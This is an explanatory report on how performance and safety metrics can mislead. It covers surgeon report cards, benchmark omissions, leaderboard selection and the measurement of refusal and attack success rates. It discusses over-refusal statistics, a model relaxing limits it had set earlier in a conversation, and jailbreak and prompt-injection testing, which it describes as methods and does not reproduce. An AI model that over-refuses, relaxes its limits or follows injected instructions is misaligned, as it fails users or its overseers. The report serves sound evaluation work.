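*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used Medicare data for 1987 to 1992 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of New York patients who went out of state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and heart attack patients became more likely to get the operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, even though New York's patients were becoming higher-risk.

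Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Dranove and colleagues also found more bypass surgery after heart attacks, but only among healthier patients. They reproduced the fall in deaths among surgery patients too, and attributed it to the choice of patients. The studies do disagree about whether surgery patients were becoming sicker or healthier. Earlier hospital costs are useful as a measure of illness because surgeons can't influence them, but they are crude, since 71% of heart attack patients had not been in hospital the year before. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, Peterson's team warned that surgeons might have changed their habits after 1992. New York began regularly releasing surgeons' individual results that year.

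At least some surgeons probably did avoid risky patients. Normand and Shahian report that 63% of Pennsylvania's cardiac surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. In a New York study, 62% of surgeons had refused at least one high-risk patient in the past year for fear of public reporting. Surgeons there also refused high-risk bypass patients more often than similar patients with a torn aorta, whose results the state didn't publish. It is less certain that avoidance harmed the sickest patients, because the evidence for that comes mainly from one study.

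Surgeons apparently reacted without first losing business. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who describe the programme from the state health department's perspective, found that hospitals with unusually high death rates treated 8.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993.

Some sorting of cases is beneficial. Dranove and colleagues found that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. A company that sends its hardest tickets to its best agent likewise serves its customers well, even though this lowers that agent's headline rate. Safeguards should correct the rate without discouraging this kind of sorting.

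Employment services have a similar problem. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme of the 1980s and 1990s, the government judged local training centres by how many trainees had jobs soon after leaving and how much they earned. Suppose training raises one applicant's chance of a job from 80% to 85% and another's from 20% to 40%. The second gains four times as much, but a centre with a target will prefer the first. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) compared these short-term measures with the programme's long-term effects, estimated from a randomised experiment, and found that the two were weakly and sometimes negatively related. However, it also found that choosing the most employable applicants (known as "creaming") made little difference to the programme's overall efficiency.

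Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid private companies and charities mainly for getting unemployed people into lasting work. To prevent creaming, it paid higher fees for groups that were expected to need more help. Providers couldn't choose who was sent to them, but they could still choose whom to help. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, describe evidence that creaming remained common, as did "parking", or giving the hardest cases very little help. The programme's nine payment groups were based on the type of benefit a person had been claiming, and people within a group differed widely in how much help they needed. A provider could therefore collect a high fee for the easiest members of a difficult group and neglect the rest.

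### Payment per resolved query

A support vendor that charges per resolution has similar incentives. Suppose it earns 99 cents for each ticket resolved, the price in Fin's example, and its agent solves 90% of easy tickets and 20% of hard ones. If an attempt costs the vendor 5 cents in computing for an easy ticket and 30 cents for a hard one, the vendor gains an average of 84 cents per easy ticket attempted and loses an average of 10 cents per hard one. It would do better to pass hard tickets to staff immediately, or to give them a cheap, superficial answer. The client would still want the agent to try, because if a person costs $10 per ticket, each attempt at a hard ticket saves the client an average of $1.80 after paying the vendor.

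This possibility follows from the prices and is not a documented practice. When computing is cheap enough, payment per resolution encourages a vendor to attempt hard tickets, because failures cost it little. A target for the resolution rate encourages the opposite, because a manager can meet it by sending difficult topics straight to staff. Fin's definition allows this, but that isn't evidence that its clients do it to make their figures look better. Fin advises companies to compare agents by resolution rate before buying one and to aim for total resolutions afterwards. This is good advice, because when the number of arrivals is fixed, more resolutions always mean a higher automation rate.

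Both kinds of target reward a generous definition of "resolved". For example, counting the retailer's 180 silent customers as resolved would raise its resolution rate and add $178 to its bill.

The client could pay more for hard tickets. At $3 per resolved ticket and a 20% success rate, the vendor would earn an average of 60 cents per attempt, enough to make hard tickets profitable. But it would also earn an extra $2.01 whenever it resolved an easy ticket that someone had labelled hard.

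### Recording cases as harder than they are

Any correction for difficulty creates an incentive to label easy cases as hard, even if no money depends on the label. In the risk adjustment example, agent A's observed-to-expected ratio was 0.97 and B's was 1.08. Each easy ticket that A's vendor relabels as hard lowers A's expected successes, initially 858, by 0.62. Relabelling 141 of A's 900 easy tickets would raise A's ratio above B's without helping any more customers.

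Bypass surgeons could also raise their patients' predicted risk by recording more risk factors. In Massachusetts' risk model, a record of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, multiplied a patient's predicted odds of dying by about three. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* that recorded risk factors became much more common in New York after the state began collecting them for its report cards. The share of patients with a record of chronic lung disease more than doubled between 1989 and 1991.

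Hospitals may have started to record real illnesses that they used to ignore. Chassin and colleagues report that the state compared samples of the submitted data with patients' medical records in 1989 and every year from 1992. The audits found no statistically significant difference between the expected death rates calculated from the submitted data and those calculated from the records. This is good evidence that hospitals were not inventing illnesses on a wide scale, although the state did no audits in 1990 or 1991. But even honest improvements in recording can exaggerate a fall in adjusted mortality, as they did at Mid Staffordshire.

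Clinical measurements can help distinguish better recording from looser recording. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* compared nine years of hospital codes with patients' test results. Hospitals coded a growing share of the patients who had objective signs of organ failure, so recording had improved. But among patients coded with acute kidney failure, the average change in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, steadily shrank. Hospitals had evidently also begun to use the code for milder cases.

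Codes affect hospitals' income as well as their ratings, because American insurers often pay more for patients with more severe diagnoses. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue* describes a study of hospital discharges in five states by the research organisation RAND. According to ACSH's *Hospital Billing*, RAND's model couldn't explain about two thirds of the increase in high-severity discharges by 2019. This unexplained share is an upper limit on inflated coding, since some of it may come from more accurate records or from illness the model missed.

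The evidence from hospitals doesn't show that AI vendors inflate difficulty labels. Few vendors publish difficulty-adjusted rates, so most have had little reason to. The incentive will grow if buyers start demanding these rates, and it will be strongest where the vendor's own software assigns the labels.

### Dropping failures from the count

Surgical report cards also depended on which operations counted. Several states published death rates only for "isolated" bypass operations, those without any other heart procedure. Normand and Shahian explain that a surgeon who expected a bad outcome could add a trivial repair, such as closing a small hole between the heart's upper chambers, to move the patient into an unreported category. A hospital could also transfer a dying patient so that the death occurred elsewhere, a practice Florence Nightingale noticed in the nineteenth century.

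Because deaths are rare, reclassifying a few can change a hospital's rating. One Massachusetts hospital had 15 deaths in 381 isolated bypass operations in 2002, or 3.9%, against an expected 2.9%. If it had moved five of those deaths into the unreported category, its rate would have been 2.7%.

Massachusetts guarded against this by counting a bypass with that small repair as an isolated bypass and by including all deaths within 30 days, wherever they occurred. Three senior surgeons also reviewed 724 charts, focusing on the most influential risk factors and on operations coded "CABG plus other". They made 835 changes to the data, each by unanimous agreement. Many of these changes probably corrected honest mistakes, so the number doesn't measure gaming, but it shows how much hospitals' coding can differ from an expert's.

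When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions wouldn't run on its systems. OpenAI disclosed this and noted that the score would be 52.1% if the omitted tasks counted as failures. If GPT-4.1 had solved them all, its score would have been 56.7%. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the tasks to raise its score. But the 4.6 points between the lowest and highest of these scores can be more than the gap between two competing models, so a developer that didn't disclose its omissions could appear to lead when it doesn't.

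### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also run a complete test several times, or on several versions of a model, and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's score. The leaderboard let some developers test privately without having to publish every variant's score.

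The researchers tested how much this could help by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

The 95% margin of about 21 points implies a standard deviation of about 11, which we can use to estimate the benefit roughly. If a developer enters several equally good copies and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will exceed the true one on average by the following amounts.

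| Copies entered | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

These gains come entirely from luck, and they shrink as each copy collects more votes. Developers normally test variants that differ, so they can gain more. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. Their simulations also produced substantial gains, but the reported sizes are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulations are therefore better evidence that selection raises scores than of how much it raises them.

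The leaderboard's organisers disputed the study, arguing that a developer who tests several models and releases the best one has released a better model rather than inflated a score. That is true when the variants really differ in quality, but a variant can also score highest by luck. Basing the published score only on votes cast after release would address this problem. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

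The study shows that developers tested many unpublished variants and that identical models can get noticeably different scores. The variants' scores remained private, so the study doesn't establish how many points Meta or anyone else gained.

Developers can select among benchmarks in the same way. Suppose two developers run equally good models on the same 20 tests, and each model scores higher on ten of them by chance. Each developer can then publish only the ten tests on which its own model leads. Readers can't detect this unless they know which tests each developer ran.

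### Safeguards and their costs

No single safeguard prevents every manoeuvre.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of tasks | Taking easier cases | Some customers get the worse agent during the trial |
| A sample chosen by an outsider | Reporting a favourable subset of tasks | The outsider needs access to a complete and perhaps confidential log |
| Strata and reference mix fixed before anyone sees the results | Choosing the adjustment that favours one system | A better split found later can't be the main result |
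| Difficulty labels by independent people who don't know the outcome | Recording cases as harder than they are | Hours of skilled work |
| Audits of exclusions | Dropping failures from the count | Expert reviewers, and delay |
| Results published for every task | Hiding weak strata or omitted tasks | Test questions or customers' data may leak |

Random assignment prevents gaming only if every assigned task is counted, including those the agent hands back to staff. Hospitals can't assign patients to surgeons at random, but Normand and Shahian mention following patients from their first referral instead, so that the data also include those whom surgeons refuse.

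An outsider can estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points from a random sample of only 400 tasks, but the sample has to come from a list that the vendor doesn't control. New York checked that hospitals had reported every bypass patient by comparing the hospitals' lists with a statewide database of discharges. A company can likewise compare its vendor's list of conversations with the records in its own ticketing system.

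Fixing the strata and the reference mix in advance matters most when neither system is better in every stratum. Suppose agent E solves 95% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, while agent F solves 85% and 45%. E leads 81% to 77% if 20% of the tasks are hard, but F leads 65% to 60% if half are. Anyone who sets the mix after seeing these results can choose the winner. The evaluator should write down the mix, and the reason for it, before the test. Analyses added later are still useful if the evaluator labels them as such.

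Labellers should not know whether the agent solved the ticket, because a reviewer who sees a failure may conclude that the ticket must have been hard. If all 90 easy tickets that agent A failed were labelled hard for this reason, its observed-to-expected ratio would rise from 0.97 to 1.03. But hiding the outcome doesn't stop a vendor's staff from deliberately labelling too many tickets as hard, which lowers the expected number of successes regardless of which tickets the agent solved. The labellers therefore also need to be independent of the vendor, and ideally they don't know which agent handled each ticket.

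An audit of exclusions can use a random sample too. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen exclusions and finds that all were proper, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of all exclusions were improper. If there are many exclusions, even 5% may be too many, and the reviewer should check more. Massachusetts audited more thoroughly, at considerable expense. In a year with 4,603 isolated bypass operations, a separate organisation checked 500 cases, including every death, in addition to the surgeons' 724 charts.

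Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a repository of benchmark results for individual questions. With such data, readers can count the missing tasks, calculate the rate for their own mix and check whether two developers reported on the same tasks. A support vendor can't publish customers' messages, but it could publish a code number, a stratum and an outcome for each ticket. Publishing individual results wouldn't reveal tickets that never entered the vendor's log, or benchmarks that a developer ran and kept secret.

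For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues propose that organisers publish every submitted variant's score permanently and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Developers might then submit fewer unfinished models and so lose useful feedback. Rescoring the chosen variant on new votes would burden developers less and still remove the benefit of luck, but it wouldn't reveal how many variants they had tried.

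Another approach is to reduce the incentive to select cases. *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality* summarises suggestions by Werner and Asch, including giving results only to the physicians they describe. Hospitals in northern New England used confidential feedback, and Normand and Shahian cite a study that found bypass deaths fell about as much there as in New York. Private results suit a team that wants to improve its own agent, but they don't help a buyer choose between vendors.

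A buyer with a small budget can combine several safeguards in one exercise. An independent reviewer draws 400 tickets at random from the company's own log and labels each ticket's difficulty from its first message. After labeling them all, the reviewer looks at what happened to each ticket, including those that the vendor left out of its rate. At one minute per label and five minutes per outcome, this takes about 40 hours.

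## Reading and adjusting refusal and attack success rates

A safety rate can look too good even when nobody manipulates it. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests. The harmful aim is blatant in 950 of them, and the model refuses them all. The other 50 disguise the aim, and the model refuses 60% of those. The overall refusal rate is 98% (980 out of 1,000), but it falls to 80% if the two types of request are given equal weight.

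The headline rate also hardly moves when the model gets worse at refusing disguised requests. If an update made the model refuse only 20% of them, the headline rate would fall by two points, to 96%, while the equally weighted rate would fall by twenty points, to 60%. A developer who tracked only the headline rate might dismiss the change as noise.

### Separate rates for harmful and harmless requests

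A model's refusal rate over all its traffic depends heavily on how many of the requests are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of its requests are harmful, it refuses 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.8%, of everything. If the harmful share rises to 10%, it refuses 9.9%, although the model hasn't changed. A second model that refuses only 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones is worse on both measures, but with 2% harmful traffic it also refuses about 2.8% of everything.

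Developers therefore need one rate for harmful requests and another, the over-refusal rate, for harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that describes the model's safety tests, reports the two separately. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic counts a response to a harmful prompt as harmless if it didn't facilitate the harm, so both refusals and safe redirections count.

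| Model | Harmless responses, API | Over-refusals, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Anthropic tested the models through the API, which other companies' software uses to access them, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the system prompt includes safety instructions. With those instructions, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses falls from 5.3% to 0.5%, and it starts refusing a few harmless requests. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on the API and worse on claude.ai, so a buyer needs to know which setup a rate describes.

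Most of Fable 5.1's two-point deficit on the API comes from one policy area, illegal substances. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the responses it flagged in that area discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The overall rate would be different with fewer drug questions or a more lenient grader.

The table gives Fable 5 an over-refusal rate of at most 0.59%, but Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, which can make a large difference to over-refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI, and about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. These outside tests were probably run with the production safeguards in place, which block some biology and cybersecurity work, and they contained more science than an ordinary user's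 requests do.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still bars work such as virology and toxicology, which has both legitimate and dangerous uses. The number of blocks alone can't show whether the change made Fable 5 less safe, because that depends on how many of the requests it now answers were harmful.

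### Ordinary and harder test sets

Models now refuse nearly all blatantly harmful requests, so developers have built harder test sets. In April 2025, OpenAI scored its o3 model and the earlier o1 on a standard set and a "challenging" one. The table gives the share of responses in four of the categories that broke no OpenAI policy.

| Category | o3, standard | o3, challenging | o1, standard | o1, challenging |
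|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate speech | 100% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| Threatening harassment | 99% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Non-violent crime | 100% | 91% | 100% | 92% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The two models look identical on the standard set. On the challenging set, o1 did better on threatening hate speech and o3 did better on self-harm, but both scored 92% overall, so someone who read only the overall scores would miss these differences. On this evidence, a company running a service for distressed teenagers should have preferred o3.

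By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting results on a different kind of test set. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. OpenAI replaced them with the Production Benchmarks, which contain conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. It built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models hadn't handled ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

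A 10% error rate on such a set therefore does not mean that ordinary users get one bad answer in ten. A test built from old models' failures also favours newer models, much as difficulty labels based on one system's results distort comparisons with others. If an old and a new model each mishandle 2% of requests, and half of those requests are the same for both, the old model scores 0% on a test built from its failures and the new one scores 50%.

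OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its set of fixed jailbreak prompts. It expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Those prompts test whether Astra learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks, but they don't remove the older models' disadvantage. A fairer comparison would collect equal numbers of failures from each model, or use a fresh random sample of requests.

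One can try to convert a score on a hard test set into an estimate for ordinary use. For o3, OpenAI measured gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts that had produced the most bias in another model, GPT-4o-mini. It judged these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic and divided the result by ten. Using a single factor is accurate only if every model's bias falls by that factor on normal traffic. There is no strong reason to expect this, since the prompts were selected using GPT-4o-mini and other models may have different weaknesses.

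Longer conversations are another harder test. In Anthropic's child safety tests on the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over several messages. On claude.ai, the figures were 99.98% and 100%.

Some of the drop on the API may come from scoring whole conversations rather than single messages. If lapses were independent, a model that responds appropriately to 98.3% of messages would get through only 84% of ten-message conversations without a lapse. The simulated users were also harder to handle, and Anthropic's reviewers saw Fable 5.1 relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation. Anthropic grades each risk area's conversations by different rules and says that readers shouldn't compare scores across areas, so an average over the areas would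 be hard to interpret.

### Goals, attempts and success

An attack success rate describes some population, but studies often don't state which one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a meaningful rate needs a distribution of harmful goals (which ones count and how often each occurs), a criterion for success, and specified attack conditions, such as the attacker's resources.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts when asked directly, without any attack, and with more than 80% in some categories. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so high compliance doesn't necessarily mean the models were unsafe. Of the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's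 policy for one and clearly wouldn't for two. The other seven were borderline.

The study that introduced the prompts concluded that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable in this category, with a success rate above 80%. But even a model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have an "attack success rate" of 90%.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the goals. If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

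1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Both figures are legitimate, but a comparison has to use the same one for every system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first rate came from the best of 392 responses per goal and the second from a single response. With 392 attempts, even a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

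They also sent unmodified prompts to Llama 2, an old open model, and took the best of 50 responses to each. This succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Another study reported 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap doesn't reliably measure how much the method adds, but much of the 88% may have come from repeated sampling.

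The average single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the best-of-k rate. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at each of 100 goals, while another always fails on five of the goals and never on the rest. Both have a single-attempt rate of 5%, but with 20 attempts per goal, the first model's rate rises to 64% and the second's stays at 5%. Because the formula applies to each goal separately, evaluators have to make repeated attempts at each goal to measure the best-of-k rate.

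OpenAI reports such a measure for Astra. Attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Researchers at Princeton similarly distinguish between an AI agent solving a task at least once and solving it every time, and they found a substantial gap between the two for every model they tested. An agent with a 90% chance of success per run will almost certainly solve the task at least once in five independent runs, but has only a 59% chance of solving it all five times.

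A per-attempt rate is still useful when it is very low. In prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious instructions in outside material to redirect an agent. On OpenAI's test of this, the share of queries handled safely rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. This is a large improvement, but it may not stop an attacker who can automate the attempts.

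### Judge error

Someone or something also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. Let t be the share of real successes that a judge recognises and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks on each system actually succeed half of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The paper's figures imply that t is 76% and f is 16% for one system, which gives a measured rate of 46%, and that t is 90% and f is 30% for the other, which gives 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily.

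An evaluator who knows t and f can reverse the calculation:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives 50% for both systems, but it requires separate values of t and f for each. It also works badly when successes are rare. If α is 1%, t is 90% and f is 3%, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged responses are safe. An evaluator who thought f was 2% would calculate a true rate of 2.1%, and one who thought it was 4% would get a negative number. When successes are this rare, it is better to have people check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest.

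The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, 520 each from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under one attack. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across judges and models. The HarmBench classifier put the rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

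Some of the judges' disagreements came from different definitions of harm, and others came from errors. OpenAI's tool missed most fake news because it has no category for misinformation, and it mistakenly flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attack testing and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

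A judge's accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them safe. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator considered successful attacks. OpenAI's tool matched the annotator's label on 92% of the responses, but a judge that labeled every response safe would have matched on 95% and missed every successful attack. Developers should therefore report t and f rather than overall accuracy.

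The human labels came from one person, and others might have labeled some responses differently. The models are also old. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can reverse a close comparison, but not that it would hide a large difference, because a second attack method had a far higher success rate than the first under all eight judges.

### Safety scores that follow reasoning ability

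Even an accurate score on a safety benchmark may measure something other than safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It used a form of item response theory that allows for several abilities. It found two dominant abilities, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning.

BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Its questions often require keeping track of who did what, so a weak model may fail because it loses track rather than because it relies on stereotypes. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. Developers count lacking this knowledge as safe, so weaker models look safer.

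This matters when a developer averages several benchmarks into one safety score. Suppose the score gives equal weight to BBQ and a set of jailbreaks. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on BBQ through better reasoning gains 15 points in "safety", even if it resists jailbreaks no better than before. Adding WMDP could offset the gain, since its score could move in the opposite direction, but the average would be even harder to interpret.

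The mix of prompts can also distort the score on a single benchmark. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. If its score is the share of prompts that a model handles correctly, a model that refuses everything gets 89%. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts mostly measured safety and the harmless ones mostly measured reasoning, which is another reason to report the two scores separately.

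Ai2 used only open models released by March 2025, and notes that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different abilities. The results show that a rise in BBQ scores isn't good evidence that a developer's safety training worked. BBQ may still be useful, since a model that stereotypes people because it reasons badly can still harm them.

### When an adversary chooses the mix

For automation, a fixed reference mix usually makes sense, because customers don't choose their questions to make a support agent fail, and nobody rearranges roads to exploit a robotaxi's weaknesses. But someone who wants help with a crime will try other kinds of requests if blatant ones fail. Once they find the stratum that the model handles worst, their chance of success depends on the refusal rate there, not the average over the test set.

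In the example with 1,000 requests, an attacker who knows to use disguised requests succeeds 40% of the time rather than 2%. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 92%. If the developer added another 10,000 blatant requests to the test, the headline refusal rate would reach 99.8%, but the attacker's chances would stay the same.

Consider two models on the same mix of 950 blatant and 50 disguised requests.

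| | Blatant requests refused | Disguised requests refused | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 99.9% | 60% | 97.9% |
| Model Q | 97% | 90% | 96.7% |

P has the higher headline rate, but a skilled attacker is four times as likely to succeed against it as against Q on a single attempt. Q is clearly the better model for preventing a rare and catastrophic act by a determined person.

However, most people who ask for something harmful may not be skilled or determined. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 harmful requests a service receives each month are blatant, and their senders give up after one refusal. P would then assist with about 50 harmful requests a month and Q with about 307. If the harms are equally serious, P is the better choice, even though looking only at the worst stratum would favor Q.

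Averages matter even more for accidental harm, where nobody is attacking the model. For example, it might give a user wrong advice about which medicines are safe to combine, or give a customer the wrong refund. The developer can measure how common each kind of request is, so an average over real traffic is a good estimate of how often these errors happen.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different harms. A low average accident rate doesn't make up for a stratum of requests in which the model reliably helps people build weapons, and a strong defence against experts doesn't help thousands of people who get bad medical advice.

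Attacks in the worst stratum are less serious if only experts with weeks to spare can carry them out than if anybody can copy them. Anthropic therefore grades jailbreaks by how far they extend attackers' abilities, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they need and how easy they are to find. An evaluator can similarly define strata partly by the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

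Chance affects the measured rate of the worst stratum more than it affects the average. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95% in each of 20 strata, and each stratum contains 30 prompts. There is about a 70% chance that at least one stratum will show a refusal rate of 87% or lower. In OpenAI's standard tests, o4-mini scored 93% on extremist propaganda, its lowest category. OpenAI noted that the category had only 30 prompts and that the model had refused 28 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 79% to 98%. A developer who finds a weak stratum should test it again with new prompts before reporting its rate.

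The opposite error, treating the lowest refusal rate in a report as the model's true minimum, is more dangerous. That rate is an optimistic estimate because testers measure only the strata they thought of, and an attacker may think of one where the model refuses less often. Open-ended searching by outside testers helps find such strata, even if it produces no rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also value attack testing as a way to find unknown failures, and their criticism is aimed at comparing rates.

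### Frequency, severity or the worst stratum

The right weights depend on the decision.

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| How much accidental harm will ordinary users suffer? | Failures weighted by frequency and severity |
| How often will the model refuse legitimate work? | Over-refusal rate, weighted by the frequency of harmless requests |
| How much casual misuse will the model assist? | Failures weighted by the frequency and severity of real harmful requests |
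| Could a determined attacker get dangerous help? | The worst stratum among the severe harms, with many attempts |

Weighting by frequency and severity means calculating

expected harm = sum over strata of (number of requests × failure rate × harm per failure)

Suppose a support agent handles 990 ordinary conversations and ten that involve large payments. It makes a mistake in 1% of the ordinary conversations, and each mistake costs $5. It makes a mistake in 10% of the large-payment conversations, and each mistake costs $5,000. The expected costs are about $50 for the ordinary conversations and $5,000 for the large payments. If an update halves the ordinary mistakes, the overall failure rate falls from 1.1% to 0.6%, but the expected cost falls by only 0.5%.

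Princeton's findings suggest this worry applies in practice. The newest agents break rules much less often overall, but incorrect charges and refunds remain their most common violation. The researchers warn that even infrequent severe failures can do enough harm to prevent deployment.

Severity weights are easy to choose when harm is measured in dollars, but much harder when one stratum contains insults and another contains help with biological weapons. Reasonable people could weight the second stratum anywhere from ten times to a million times more heavily than the first, and that choice could determine whether it barely affects the average or dominates it. For such harms, a developer should set a separate limit for each stratum, so that good results on insults can't compensate for bad ones on weapons. Where weights are necessary, the developer should publish them before the test and report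 the unweighted rates alongside the weighted ones.

Worst-stratum reporting can encourage over-refusal, because a developer can always raise the lowest refusal rate by making the model more cautious. Nurses and security engineers may then lose answers they need. Evaluators should measure over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble the worst stratum, since an average over all harmless traffic would hide the loss, just as overall averages hide rare failures.

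### How many tests a rare failure requires

Severe failures may be rare, and a small test will often find none. Suppose a model has a failure rate of p in some stratum, and testers send it n independent requests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

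Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If a model refuses all of 50 disguised requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Anthropic reports that the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. The pooled success rate is 1%, but that attacker's true rate could be as high as 3% for harmful queries and about 6% for dual-use ones.

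| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A single failure raises these requirements by more than half, because the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

These numbers apply to each stratum. Anthropic's tests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, or 112 combinations. To rule out a 1% failure rate in every combination, a developer would need 300 prompts for each, or 33,600 in all. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to test severe strata most heavily and accept wider uncertainty about minor ones. The developer then needs to reweight the overall rate, since the test mix no longer matches real traffic.

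The rule assumes that the requests are independent, and near-copies aren't. Anthropic's newest test of influence operations generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If a model passed all 160, the rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 2%. But if conversations from the same scenario always passed or failed together, the test would contain only 16 independent results, and the exact limit would be 17%. The correct limit would probably be between the two.

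If the judge detects only a share t of real failures, the limit rises to 3/(tn). In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes the human annotator found, so t was about 56%. With such a judge, 300 tests with no recorded failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1.8%.

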